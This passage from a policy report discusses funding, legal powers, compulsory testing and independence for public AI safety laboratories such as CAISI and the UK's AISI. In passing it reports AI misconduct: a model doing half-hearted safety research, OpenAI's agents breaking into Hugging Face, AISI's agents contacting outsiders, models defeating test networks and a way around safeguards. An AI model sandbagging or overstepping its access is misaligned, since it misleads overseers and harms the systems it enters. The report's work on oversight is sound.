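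*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked for $28 million for fiscal 2027. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year, while a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would provide $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress must still vote to provide the money.

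| Institution or plan | Date | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centre (now CAISSI) | Fiscal 2026 | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan | Less than a third of AISI's |
| The same, as requested | Fiscal 2027 | $28m | – |
| The same, under H.R. 9363 | Fiscal 2027–2032 | $20m | Up to 15 experts on special pay |
| The same, under the draft Great American AI Act | Fiscal 2027–2029 | $100m on average | Some experts on special pay |
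| Institute for Progress, "limited" CAISI | 2026 estimate | $26m | – |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" CAISI | 2026 estimate | $84m | – |
| AISI | 2026 | £66m (about $89m) | Over 100 technical |
| CAISI+ | 2025 proposal | $67–155m, after $155–275m to set up | 80–150 technical |
| National AI Laboratory, prototype | Proposal | A few tens of millions of dollars | Dozens, including support staff |
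| National AI Laboratory, full size | Proposal | Compared with an institute that costs about $130m | Compared with the same institute's 700 |

Most of the serious estimates for a full-sized testing institute range from about $70 million to $155 million. Obernolte told Kratsios that the centre would probably need close to $100 million, though at the committee's vote in June he had said that nobody could yet know the exact amount. The Institute for Progress thinks $26 million would pay for basic tests and standards but leave little capacity for working with companies or other countries.

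The full-sized National AI Laboratory is the hardest to judge. The Institute for Progress allows $350,000 for each technical post. If the laboratory had 700 staff at that rate, staff alone would cost $245 million a year. The Software Engineering Institute's size and budget are therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory of AI experts would cost.

The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain gives AISI. This comparison is a weak reason to spend that much, because a test costs about the same in either country. An estimate based on the work to be done, such as the Institute's own $84 million, is more useful.

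In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, this would bring AISI's budget to about £106 million a year. The American centre has to grow while its parent body, NIST, faces a proposed cut to its laboratory programmes from $844 million to $725 million in the House's draft budget for fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal.

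The Institute for Progress suggests that the administration could move money from elsewhere in NIST or draw on the Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses, and that other agencies could pay the centre to test models for them. But one-off money is a poor basis for hiring people who already have secure, better-paid jobs. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a multi-year budget for CAISI+, with an outside review after three years.

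### A sample budget for 100 technical staff

The first version of this budget assumes federal pay and light use of AI. The Institute for Progress multiplies a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 per technical post. It adds 10% for other overhead, then another 10% for contracts and grants.

Estimates of non-technical staff vary. The Institute allows one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and counts policy staff separately. The Federation's shares for policy and support imply at least 33 people for every 100 technical staff. The sample has 32, at an assumed $250,000 each.

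The first version also includes the 512 rented GPUs and the tests described under compute, plus $200 of AI use per technical employee per working day. The second version raises pay to the industry levels that the Federation reports, with 90 people earning twice the federal cap and ten earning five times it. It also pays for much longer tests and gives each technical employee $2,400 of AI use a day, as much as OpenAI's median researcher used in 2026.

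| Annual cost | Federal pay, light AI use | Industry pay, heavy AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 technical staff | $35.0m | $60.4m |
| 32 managers, lawyers, policy and support staff | $8.0m | $8.0m |
| Other overhead | $4.3m | $4.3m |
| Outside experts and grants | $4.7m | $4.7m |
| 512 rented GPUs | $11.2m | $11.2m |
| AI use, for tests and by staff | $5.1m | $68.5m |
| Total | $68.3m | $157.1m |

Spending on AI use grows by far the fastest, rising more than thirteenfold and accounting for over 70% of the difference between the two totals. Technical staff costs rise by less than 75%, even though every salary at least doubles.

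The totals are close to the two ends of the Federation's range for CAISI+, but this is partly a coincidence. The Federation's range is based on 80 to 150 technical staff, whereas the sample keeps the number at 100 and changes what they earn and use. The Institute's compute allowance, 8% of staff and overhead costs, would be only $3.8 million here, which would not pay for the GPUs. Neither version includes the cost of building or guarding an SL-5 facility.

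Raising ten senior researchers' pay from the federal cap to five times the cap would cost $7.8 million, or 11% of the first budget. A government that won't pay everyone at industry rates could still afford to pay them to team leaders. Colleagues earning a fifth as much might resent this, but without good leaders the laboratory could waste much more than $7.8 million.

### How many people will agents replace?

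AI agents can already do some of the laboratory's work, but they may cost more than the people they help. A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day uses $600,000 of it in a year of 250 working days, while the researcher's own post costs $350,000. Together they cost as much as 2.7 researchers without AI, so on cost alone, the AI is worth buying only if it makes the researcher at least 2.7 times as productive. At the industry pay in the second budget, the threshold falls to about 2.

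Whether agents reach that threshold depends on which parts of the job they speed up. Suppose the technical staff spend half their time writing code and running tests, 30% reading transcripts, and 20% designing experiments and dealing with companies. If agents make the coding and testing five times as fast, 60 people can do the work of 100. If agents also make the reading five times as fast, 36 people can do it, so each person does about 2.8 times as much work, just above the threshold of 2.7.

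A laboratory has good reason to be careful about using models to read transcripts, given AISI's experience with automated searches for cheating and OpenAI's with GPT-6 Astra's half-hearted safety research. If it relied on a developer's model for this work, it could miss the faults it was looking for.

Agents could still be worth their cost if the laboratory can't hire enough people. If it can fill only 60 of its 100 technical posts, agents that speed up coding and testing would let those 60 people do the planned work. With agents, the laboratory would probably need fewer junior engineers, but about the same number of weapons specialists, experiment designers and people companies trust with their secrets. If it cut too many junior posts, it would have nobody to promote and would have to compete with the developers for every senior hire.

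Agents may also create more work for the laboratory. The Institute for Progress expects many tests to run for years before they need major changes, which would free engineers for other jobs. But two models have already beaten AISI's hardest simulated network, which suggests that engineers who finish one set of tests may have to start on a harder one straight away.

Cutting posts before agents can do the work would be risky. The laboratory could instead have a single budget for staff and AI use, and let its director move money between them as agents improve. It should also measure how often agents miss problems. If agents review 10,000 transcripts, staff can reread a random sample of 300 that the agents passed. If staff find no problems in the sample, the share of passed transcripts with missed problems is probably below about 1%. At 20 minutes per transcript, the check would take 100 hours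 of staff time.

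## Legal status and powers

A laboratory's legal form determines who can reorganise or close it, and its powers determine what it can demand from developers. The two choices are partly separate, since a parliament could give strong powers to a small office in a ministry or no powers to a large permanent institution.

Greater powers can also discourage voluntary sharing. A developer that has to hand over some things may stop volunteering others, especially if a regulator can use the laboratory's findings against it.

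### Choosing a legal form

AISI and CAISSI are both offices inside government departments. A minister can create such an office without a new law, which helps explain why AISI opened so quickly, but a later minister can change it just as easily. Between them, the two offices have changed names three times since 2023. CAISSI's officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

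A statute gives a laboratory duties that only the legislature can change. H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026, would give the American centre such duties. A statute doesn't guarantee funding, but it can create powers that a laboratory can't give itself, such as penalties for companies that withhold a model or lie about it.

An FFRDC takes longer to set up. According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal rules would require the Commerce Department to show that no existing organisation could do the work, that the department could fund the laboratory with reasonable continuity, and that the operator would be autonomous and free of conflicts of interest. The department would also need enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's results, so an FFRDC could not simply replace the American centre.

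The department would then publish at least three notices over 90 days, invite comments, and submit the plan to a White House procurement office for review. It would choose a contractor and sign a sponsoring agreement, which can last up to five years before renewal. For Commerce's existing cybersecurity FFRDC, the process took about 17 months, from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014.

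A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) cannot issue orders to companies, so its sponsor would have to obtain the models. The center also depends on its sponsor for work. The Energy Department, for example, tightened oversight of its FFRDCs after concerns about how the department managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

A treaty organisation would be the slowest to create, because member states would have to agree on its powers and then pass laws requiring their companies to cooperate. In the 2023 plan for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested an international agency to enforce safety rules. A British parliamentary committee is collecting evidence on a possible global convention in 2027, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*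 (2026).

The most practical order for a national laboratory is probably to start as an office, get a statute as soon as possible, and add a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) if civil service pay keeps it from hiring. The office could begin testing at once and would later have the expertise to supervise the contractor running the center.

### Voluntary agreements and Executive Order 14409

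Voluntary agreements need no legislation, and a developer may show a laboratory more than a law would have required if it knows it can stop sharing when the laboratory breaks its trust. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

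The American government chose a voluntary system in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the tests cover only hacking, a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside the system.

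The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for most of the tests discussed earlier, provided the developer supplies everything on the first day.

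The NSA helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that existing federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, since they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. However, these centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

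The NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it might want to use a model that hacks well. The order makes access subject to confidentiality terms and limits on use, and a developer would be wise to insist that a copy supplied for testing be used only for that.

The administration had settled the details of the tests by 3 August, but the official who announced this did not immediately explain how the government would measure performance or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also found that many details remained confidential. Secrecy may make developers more willing to talk, but it prevents outsiders from judging the quality of the tests.

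### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a plan for federal legislation, would make testing compulsory. Once the American centre had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. The centre would test the models and their safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block a release. The developer would make the final decision and would have to publish the findings and its response.

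The law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If the centre missed it because of a shortage of staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This design should do little to discourage candour, because the worst result for a developer is an unfavourable public report. It would also give the laboratory access to models from companies that refused to sign an agreement, but its weakness is the deadline.

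Suppose the law allows the laboratory six weeks to evaluate a model before release, a full evaluation takes one team four weeks, and the laboratory has two teams. Four developers submit models in the same week. The teams finish two evaluations in week four and are halfway through the other two when the deadline passes. The developers of the last two models can then release them, even if the unfinished tests would have found a serious problem.

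The laboratory could meet every deadline by spending less time on each model. Its two teams have a combined 12 weeks before the deadline, or three weeks for each of the four models. If the laboratory lost one team, each model would get a week and a half. All four developers could still truthfully announce that the government had evaluated their models. This might be worse than missing the deadline, because the public would not know how much the laboratory had left out of its evaluations.

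A developer could also cause the delay, for example by taking three weeks to supply a version of its model without safeguards. OpenAI's plan makes no exception for this. Under the law, the time limit should start only once the laboratory has the access it is entitled to.

In the same plan, OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would reduce the problem slightly. This would give companies that sell to the government a reason to let the laboratory finish its evaluation, but not those that sell only to the public.

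Khan (2026) raises the deadline as a central objection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology. The requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest, and a staff shortage would lead to automatic permission. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. In the example above, two more weeks would let the laboratory finish all four evaluations.

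If the laboratory could extend its testing without limit, an administration that disliked a company could block its model's release without giving a reason. The law could allow one extension per model and require the laboratory to name the test it still had to complete.

Khan also argues that the evaluation would be closer to advisory than mandatory, because a developer could release a model against the centre's advice. OpenAI would keep companies liable for severe harm, but neither a lawsuit nor a published warning can undo a catastrophe, so the objection is strong for the worst risks. For smaller risks, publishing the warning might be enough, because a company that had ignored a written government warning would find it hard to defend itself in court.

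OpenAI wants the federal system to replace state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before the centre was ready, neither system would be working. OpenAI also wants the centre to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure this yet, and the centre would develop one with the companies it was measuring. Khan accepts that the companies' expertise is necessary but thinks the public body should have the final say on the methods.

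Under OpenAI's plan, private organisations certified by the centre would carry out periodic assessments. Khan doubts this is necessary with only about five frontier developers, since the government could probably do the assessments itself sooner than it could create a new industry.

A country without its own leading developers would gain less from compulsory testing than a country with them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a legal right of access to models among ten gaps in British law, but most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there. This would work only if companies valued the British market enough to comply.

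### Compulsory information

A law could also require companies to report regularly on what pre-release tests miss, such as internal use of models and problems during training, whether or not they are about to release a model.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the most detailed plan. Each developer would report every quarter on how much of its AI research it had automated, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of that work people had checked. Developers would have four business days to report a major change. ARI adapted this system from the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

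These rules would apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies currently meet both conditions.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes stationing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to their models and facilities. The examiners would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level on a published hazard scale. They could notice things a company would not think to report, but they would depend on employees to explain them. Employees may be less open with an examiner based at the company than with a researcher who visits occasionally.

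A reporting duty also has to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw for which a regulator would fine it $50 million, and the laboratory has a 30% chance of finding the flaw by itself. Reporting the flaw costs $50 million, while keeping quiet costs an average of $15 million (0.3 × $50 million), so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet.

The law could remove the fine for companies that report their own problems, so that staying silent would cost more than reporting. Alternatively, it could fine a company $200 million for concealment, which would raise the average cost of silence to $60 million. ARI's plan combines parts of both approaches. Nobody would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, but a company that knowingly made false statements would.

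The November framework proposes penalties for companies that knowingly hide serious risks in AI for defence, but only when harm results. This gives a company little reason to report a flaw it expects to fix before anyone gets hurt.

### Power to delay or block a release

A power to block releases would solve the problem Khan found in OpenAI's plan, but it would also make the laboratory a regulator unless another body decided which releases to block. Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with one Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

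ARI proposes that the government set binding minimum standards and that government examiners check compliance. In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or releasing a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force during the court case, but only for a fixed period. The American centre would give the regulator technical advice, and private verifiers might later take over some examinations.

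In September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further and proposed a framework that would bar developers from releasing a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

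Members of the House introduced two relevant bills in July. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The other bill, introduced after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

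The European Commission already has powers of this kind under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. It can ask for access to the model through the provider's servers or by other technical means, including through its source code. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk across the Union, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

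The Commission can require developers to provide what AISI can only request. But it both tests models and punishes companies, so developers have good reason to give it only what the law requires.

| Plan or law | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | The American centre, with certified private assessors | Nobody except the developer |
| ARI's plan | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
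| Cantwell's framework | Independent auditors and government experts | Release waits for a successful audit |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, within the EU |

#### The export order of June 2026

The United States government has already restricted access to AI models without any of these new laws. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter under its export control powers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models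 from all users.

The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

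A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, passing a government test did not protect the company when another part of the government disagreed.

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The department noted in its letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes these events as the beginnings of government control over frontier releases. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to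 Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order had few of the procedures that a law written for the purpose might include. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Under ARI's rules, the order would have expired on 15 June unless the government had gone to court. It is also unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, according to the Harvard Law Review.

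A blocking power makes it more expensive for developers to report flaws, even if the law protects them from fines when they do. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and its developer expects an 18-day ban if it reports a flaw. Reporting would cost $180 million in lost sales. If the developer keeps quiet, the laboratory has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, and discovery leads to the same ban plus a fine. The fine would have to exceed $420 million for silence to have a higher expected cost than reporting (0.3 × $600 million = $180 million). With a 60% chance of discovery, a fine above $120 million would be enough.

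Real companies also care about their reputations, and employees may report a flaw that their managers want to hide. But the figures show why a government with a weak laboratory should be cautious about relying on blocking powers. Developers would disclose less, and the laboratory would not find enough problems on its own to make up for the lost information.

The safest arrangement is probably a separate regulator that can issue short-term emergency orders under court supervision. The laboratory could give the regulator evidence of severe and immediate danger, and share routine findings only with the developer concerned.

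### Compelled joint research

Hammond's compulsory joint venture would need the strongest power, because the leading companies would have to do safety and alignment research together.

A power to compel companies to take part could bring together experts who now work for competitors, and it would prevent a company from benefiting without contributing. It might also make the companies less candid than weaker powers would. A government can order a company to send researchers to a meeting, but it can't easily tell whether they are sharing their best ideas. The company could send less experienced people and keep its most promising methods for its own products.

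Hammond wanted independent research organisations to have a large say in the programme, or even run it. That would help stop the biggest companies from controlling it. A laboratory could test the idea on a smaller scale by paying companies to lend researchers for a specific project, such as investigating a flaw that several models share.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing on prices, dividing up customers or limiting what they sell. Felstead identifies these practices and the exchange of commercially sensitive information as possible concerns when AI developers cooperate on safety.

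The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. Joint tests and reports of past incidents mostly make products better and leave the companies free to compete. An agreement to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous is riskier, because it limits output even though its purpose is safety. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the sequel to its June plan, proposes to slow frontier AI development partly through "collective action among frontier labs", which might include such agreements.

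Felstead argues that even a mistaken fear of prosecution can stop companies from cooperating. Until 2024 the American competition authorities had joint guidelines recognising that cooperation between rivals can benefit consumers. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. In its June plan, OpenAI calls for legal certainty for developers who share test methods, information about threats and lessons from incidents.

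Felstead recommends new guidance or legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. One American precedent is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which companies that register a joint research venture pay only actual damages if they lose a competition case, instead of the usual triple damages. A similar law for AI safety could cover joint tests and incident reports while leaving agreements on prices or customers illegal.

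A public laboratory can reduce the risk of coordination between rivals by acting as an intermediary, as AISI's founders intended, but rivals can also coordinate through an intermediary. If the laboratory told company B that company A was postponing its next model until March, B could slow down too. The laboratory should therefore share flaws, tests and fixes, but never product plans, prices or release dates. A pause required by law is less of a problem because the companies have not agreed on it among themselves.

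An exemption could help the largest developers at the expense of smaller ones. Khan warns that industry can more easily shape a single set of standards, and that compulsory audits and evaluations could raise costs for new frontier developers. The authorities could reduce this risk by letting smaller developers join any exempted project and by setting an end date for the exemption.

### Trade secrets and limits on how regulators use findings

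A developer risks less by sharing information if the law protects that information from leaks and freedom-of-information requests. ARI would keep companies' reports on automated research confidential and publish only summaries of the parts about safety and oversight. This protection should still apply when the laboratory gives the information to an outside expert or another agency.

Protection that is too broad would let companies hide their failures. OpenAI's plan allows developers to remove trade secrets and security details from their public reports, and Khan argues that these categories could cover almost anything. Khan proposes that companies file the full version confidentially with a regulator, which could check what they had removed. The law could also protect details of how a company built its model, but not the fact that the model has a dangerous flaw.

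Aviation offers a precedent for limiting how regulators may use safety reports. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules prevent it from using those reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA can study the reports for problems many pilots share, much as a public AI laboratory would study flaws in several companies' models.

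A similar rule for AI would stop a regulator from using a developer's own voluntary report to fine it. The regulator could still order the developer to fix the problem and punish it using evidence from elsewhere. If the regulator could not use that other evidence, a company could avoid any penalty by reporting everything just before an investigation. The rule should also exclude deliberate concealment and cases of imminent severe harm, which ARI would require examiners to report at once.

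Only a statute that binds the rest of the government could assure a developer that what it tells the laboratory will not lead to a ban from another office. An agreement with the laboratory cannot give that assurance. The American testing centre and the office that controls exports both belong to the Commerce Department, yet the centre's agreement with Anthropic did not prevent the export order of June 2026.

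## Independence and publication

A public AI safety laboratory depends on a government for money and on developers for models, and both may sometimes prefer that it withhold its findings. In 2026 the American centre's troubles came mostly from its own government. Britain's AISI has no stronger legal protection but has published far more.

### The American centre in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, then called CAISI. The White House removed Burns four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for every lawful purpose. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, saying it had selected someone else while Burns was still in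 the onboarding process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

The replacement was Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). A letter from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China cites reports that the White House forced Fall out (Khanna, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the agency's acting director. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

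The centre also became less open. On 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Days later, staff had to remove the announcement from the website without being told why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The reported reason, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, was a growing fear that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

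The centre did publish some of its work after that. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 8 July, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI followed two weeks later. Both models are Chinese. There may be an innocent explanation, since anyone could download GLM-5.2 and the centre probably owed its developer no confidentiality. Still, the centre told Americans about the weaknesses of Chinese models while keeping its reports on American ones private.

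Even the centre's evaluations of Chinese models seem to have become narrower. Trump's AI Action Plan told the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cites reports that the latest evaluations left this out.

Members of both parties in Congress objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter on 26 June that the centre be as free as possible to publish, because open findings help other researchers (Budd, 2026). On 13 August Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the changes of director, the deleted page and the blocked reports.

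In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Under this plan, an official who had stopped the centre's reports would supervise some of the people responsible for them. By November, former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

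### Would closeness to the president help?

According to ABC News, some critics worry that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The public accounts from 2026 describe blocked reports but no altered results.

Blocking reports can mislead people just as badly, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a laboratory evaluates 20 models and finds serious problems in eight. If officials release all 12 favourable reports but only two of the unfavourable ones, the public sees problems in two of 14 models, or 14%, when the laboratory found them in 40%.

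Others told ABC News that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June lend this some support. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the planned move. Kratsios had told Congress in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, so at least one of its new supervisors might argue for a larger budget.

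A public laboratory can be close to political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and AISI has continued to publish since it moved to the Cabinet Office in July. A laboratory's director could brief the president daily without losing independence if nobody at the briefing could stop a report. The American plan is worrying because the officials who would bring the centre closer to the president have already shown that they can stop its reports.

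It could also reduce some developers' cooperation with the centre. Earlier in 2026, Cairncross's office proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. A White House office is less secretive than an intelligence agency, but the difference might not matter much to a foreign developer.

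### How developers can soften findings

A laboratory that relies on companies to give it access voluntarily has a reason to soften its criticism. If it publishes a harsh report, the company can refuse to share its next model. The laboratory would then lose future findings and one of its main attractions for recruits.

Staff might soften or delay findings about a company's model without the company ever complaining. They could describe an attack that worked in three runs out of ten as "possible in some conditions", delay publication until after the launch, or leave out an unflattering comparison with a rival. Staff could defend each of these choices on its own, which makes pressure from the company hard to prove.

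There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a report in this way. AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra was severe, and OpenAI's system card summarised the problem when the model came out. But readers can't tell whether an institute has decided, out of caution, not to write a report.

The laboratory can protect itself by settling the terms of publication before it receives a model. Every developer could get ten working days to point out factual errors and trade secrets in a draft, with no right to veto the rest. The laboratory could also publish a list of the models it asked for and did not get. A company that withdrew after a bad report would have to explain itself to customers and journalists. The list would have less effect on a company that sold little to the public.

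Developers can also influence the rules for testing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework under Executive Order 14409 and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). A White House official said the administration was talking to many more companies. Developers know which tests are practical, so it makes sense to consult them, but because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the edits corrected technical mistakes or lowered the standard. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration about this influence in October.

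ARI (2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, made a related complaint to Trump in September. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees.

### Former employers, future employers and shares

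Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models, including Burns, Leung and the American centre's Paul Christiano, have worked for the companies that build them. They know where to look for faults, but they may trust former colleagues too much, or too little if they left on bad terms.

The jobs that staff hope to get later may be a bigger problem than their previous jobs. A tester who wants to join a company at several times the government salary has a reason not to embarrass it. Such moves can also make a laboratory look partisan. Fortune (2026) mentions a former Biden official who became Anthropic's head of "beneficial deployments". It suggests that such hires may have worsened the company's relations with Trump's technology advisers.

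Owning shares in a developer creates the most direct conflict of interest. If a bad report lowered the developer's share price by 5%, a tester with $2 million in its shares would lose $100,000, more than half the top federal salary. The rule that recruits must sell their shares should therefore also require them to give up any shares they have yet to receive and any right to return to their old job.

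The laboratory can treat past employment more leniently. For the first two years, a researcher who came from an AI developer could test only other developers' models, and each report could name anyone who stood aside. If the administration was worried about a conflict of interest, a rule like this would have given it an alternative to removing Burns. A deputy could have made the decisions about OpenAI and Anthropic, although it would have been a serious drawback for the director to have no say over two of the most important developers.

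A ban on joining developers after leaving the laboratory would discourage some good recruits, who may see the laboratory as a stage in a career. A one-year ban that covers only the companies whose models the person recently tested would discourage fewer. The laboratory could reduce the effect further by paying part of the person's salary during that year.

### AISI's record on publication

AISI publishes its own studies, and developers publish some of its findings in system cards. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported problems to the companies privately, but in that case nobody else can judge its work.

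AISI also explains some of its choices in advance. In its study of open-weight models, UK AISI says that it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate to lead in cyber capability when it came out, and that it intends to test Kimi K3 on the same basis once the weights are public. Readers can therefore ask about the Kimi K3 results if they never appear. Any laboratory could easily do the same.

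AISI's prompt account of its July incident is better evidence of openness, because it could not blame a company for much of what went wrong. It might have had trouble keeping the incident secret, since its agents had contacted outsiders, but it could have published a much vaguer account. A laboratory can more easily persuade companies to report their failures if it reports its own.

However, this record depends on habit and ministers' goodwill. A future prime minister could stop AISI's reports as easily as the American officials stopped the centre's in June.

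### Dangerous findings and public accountability

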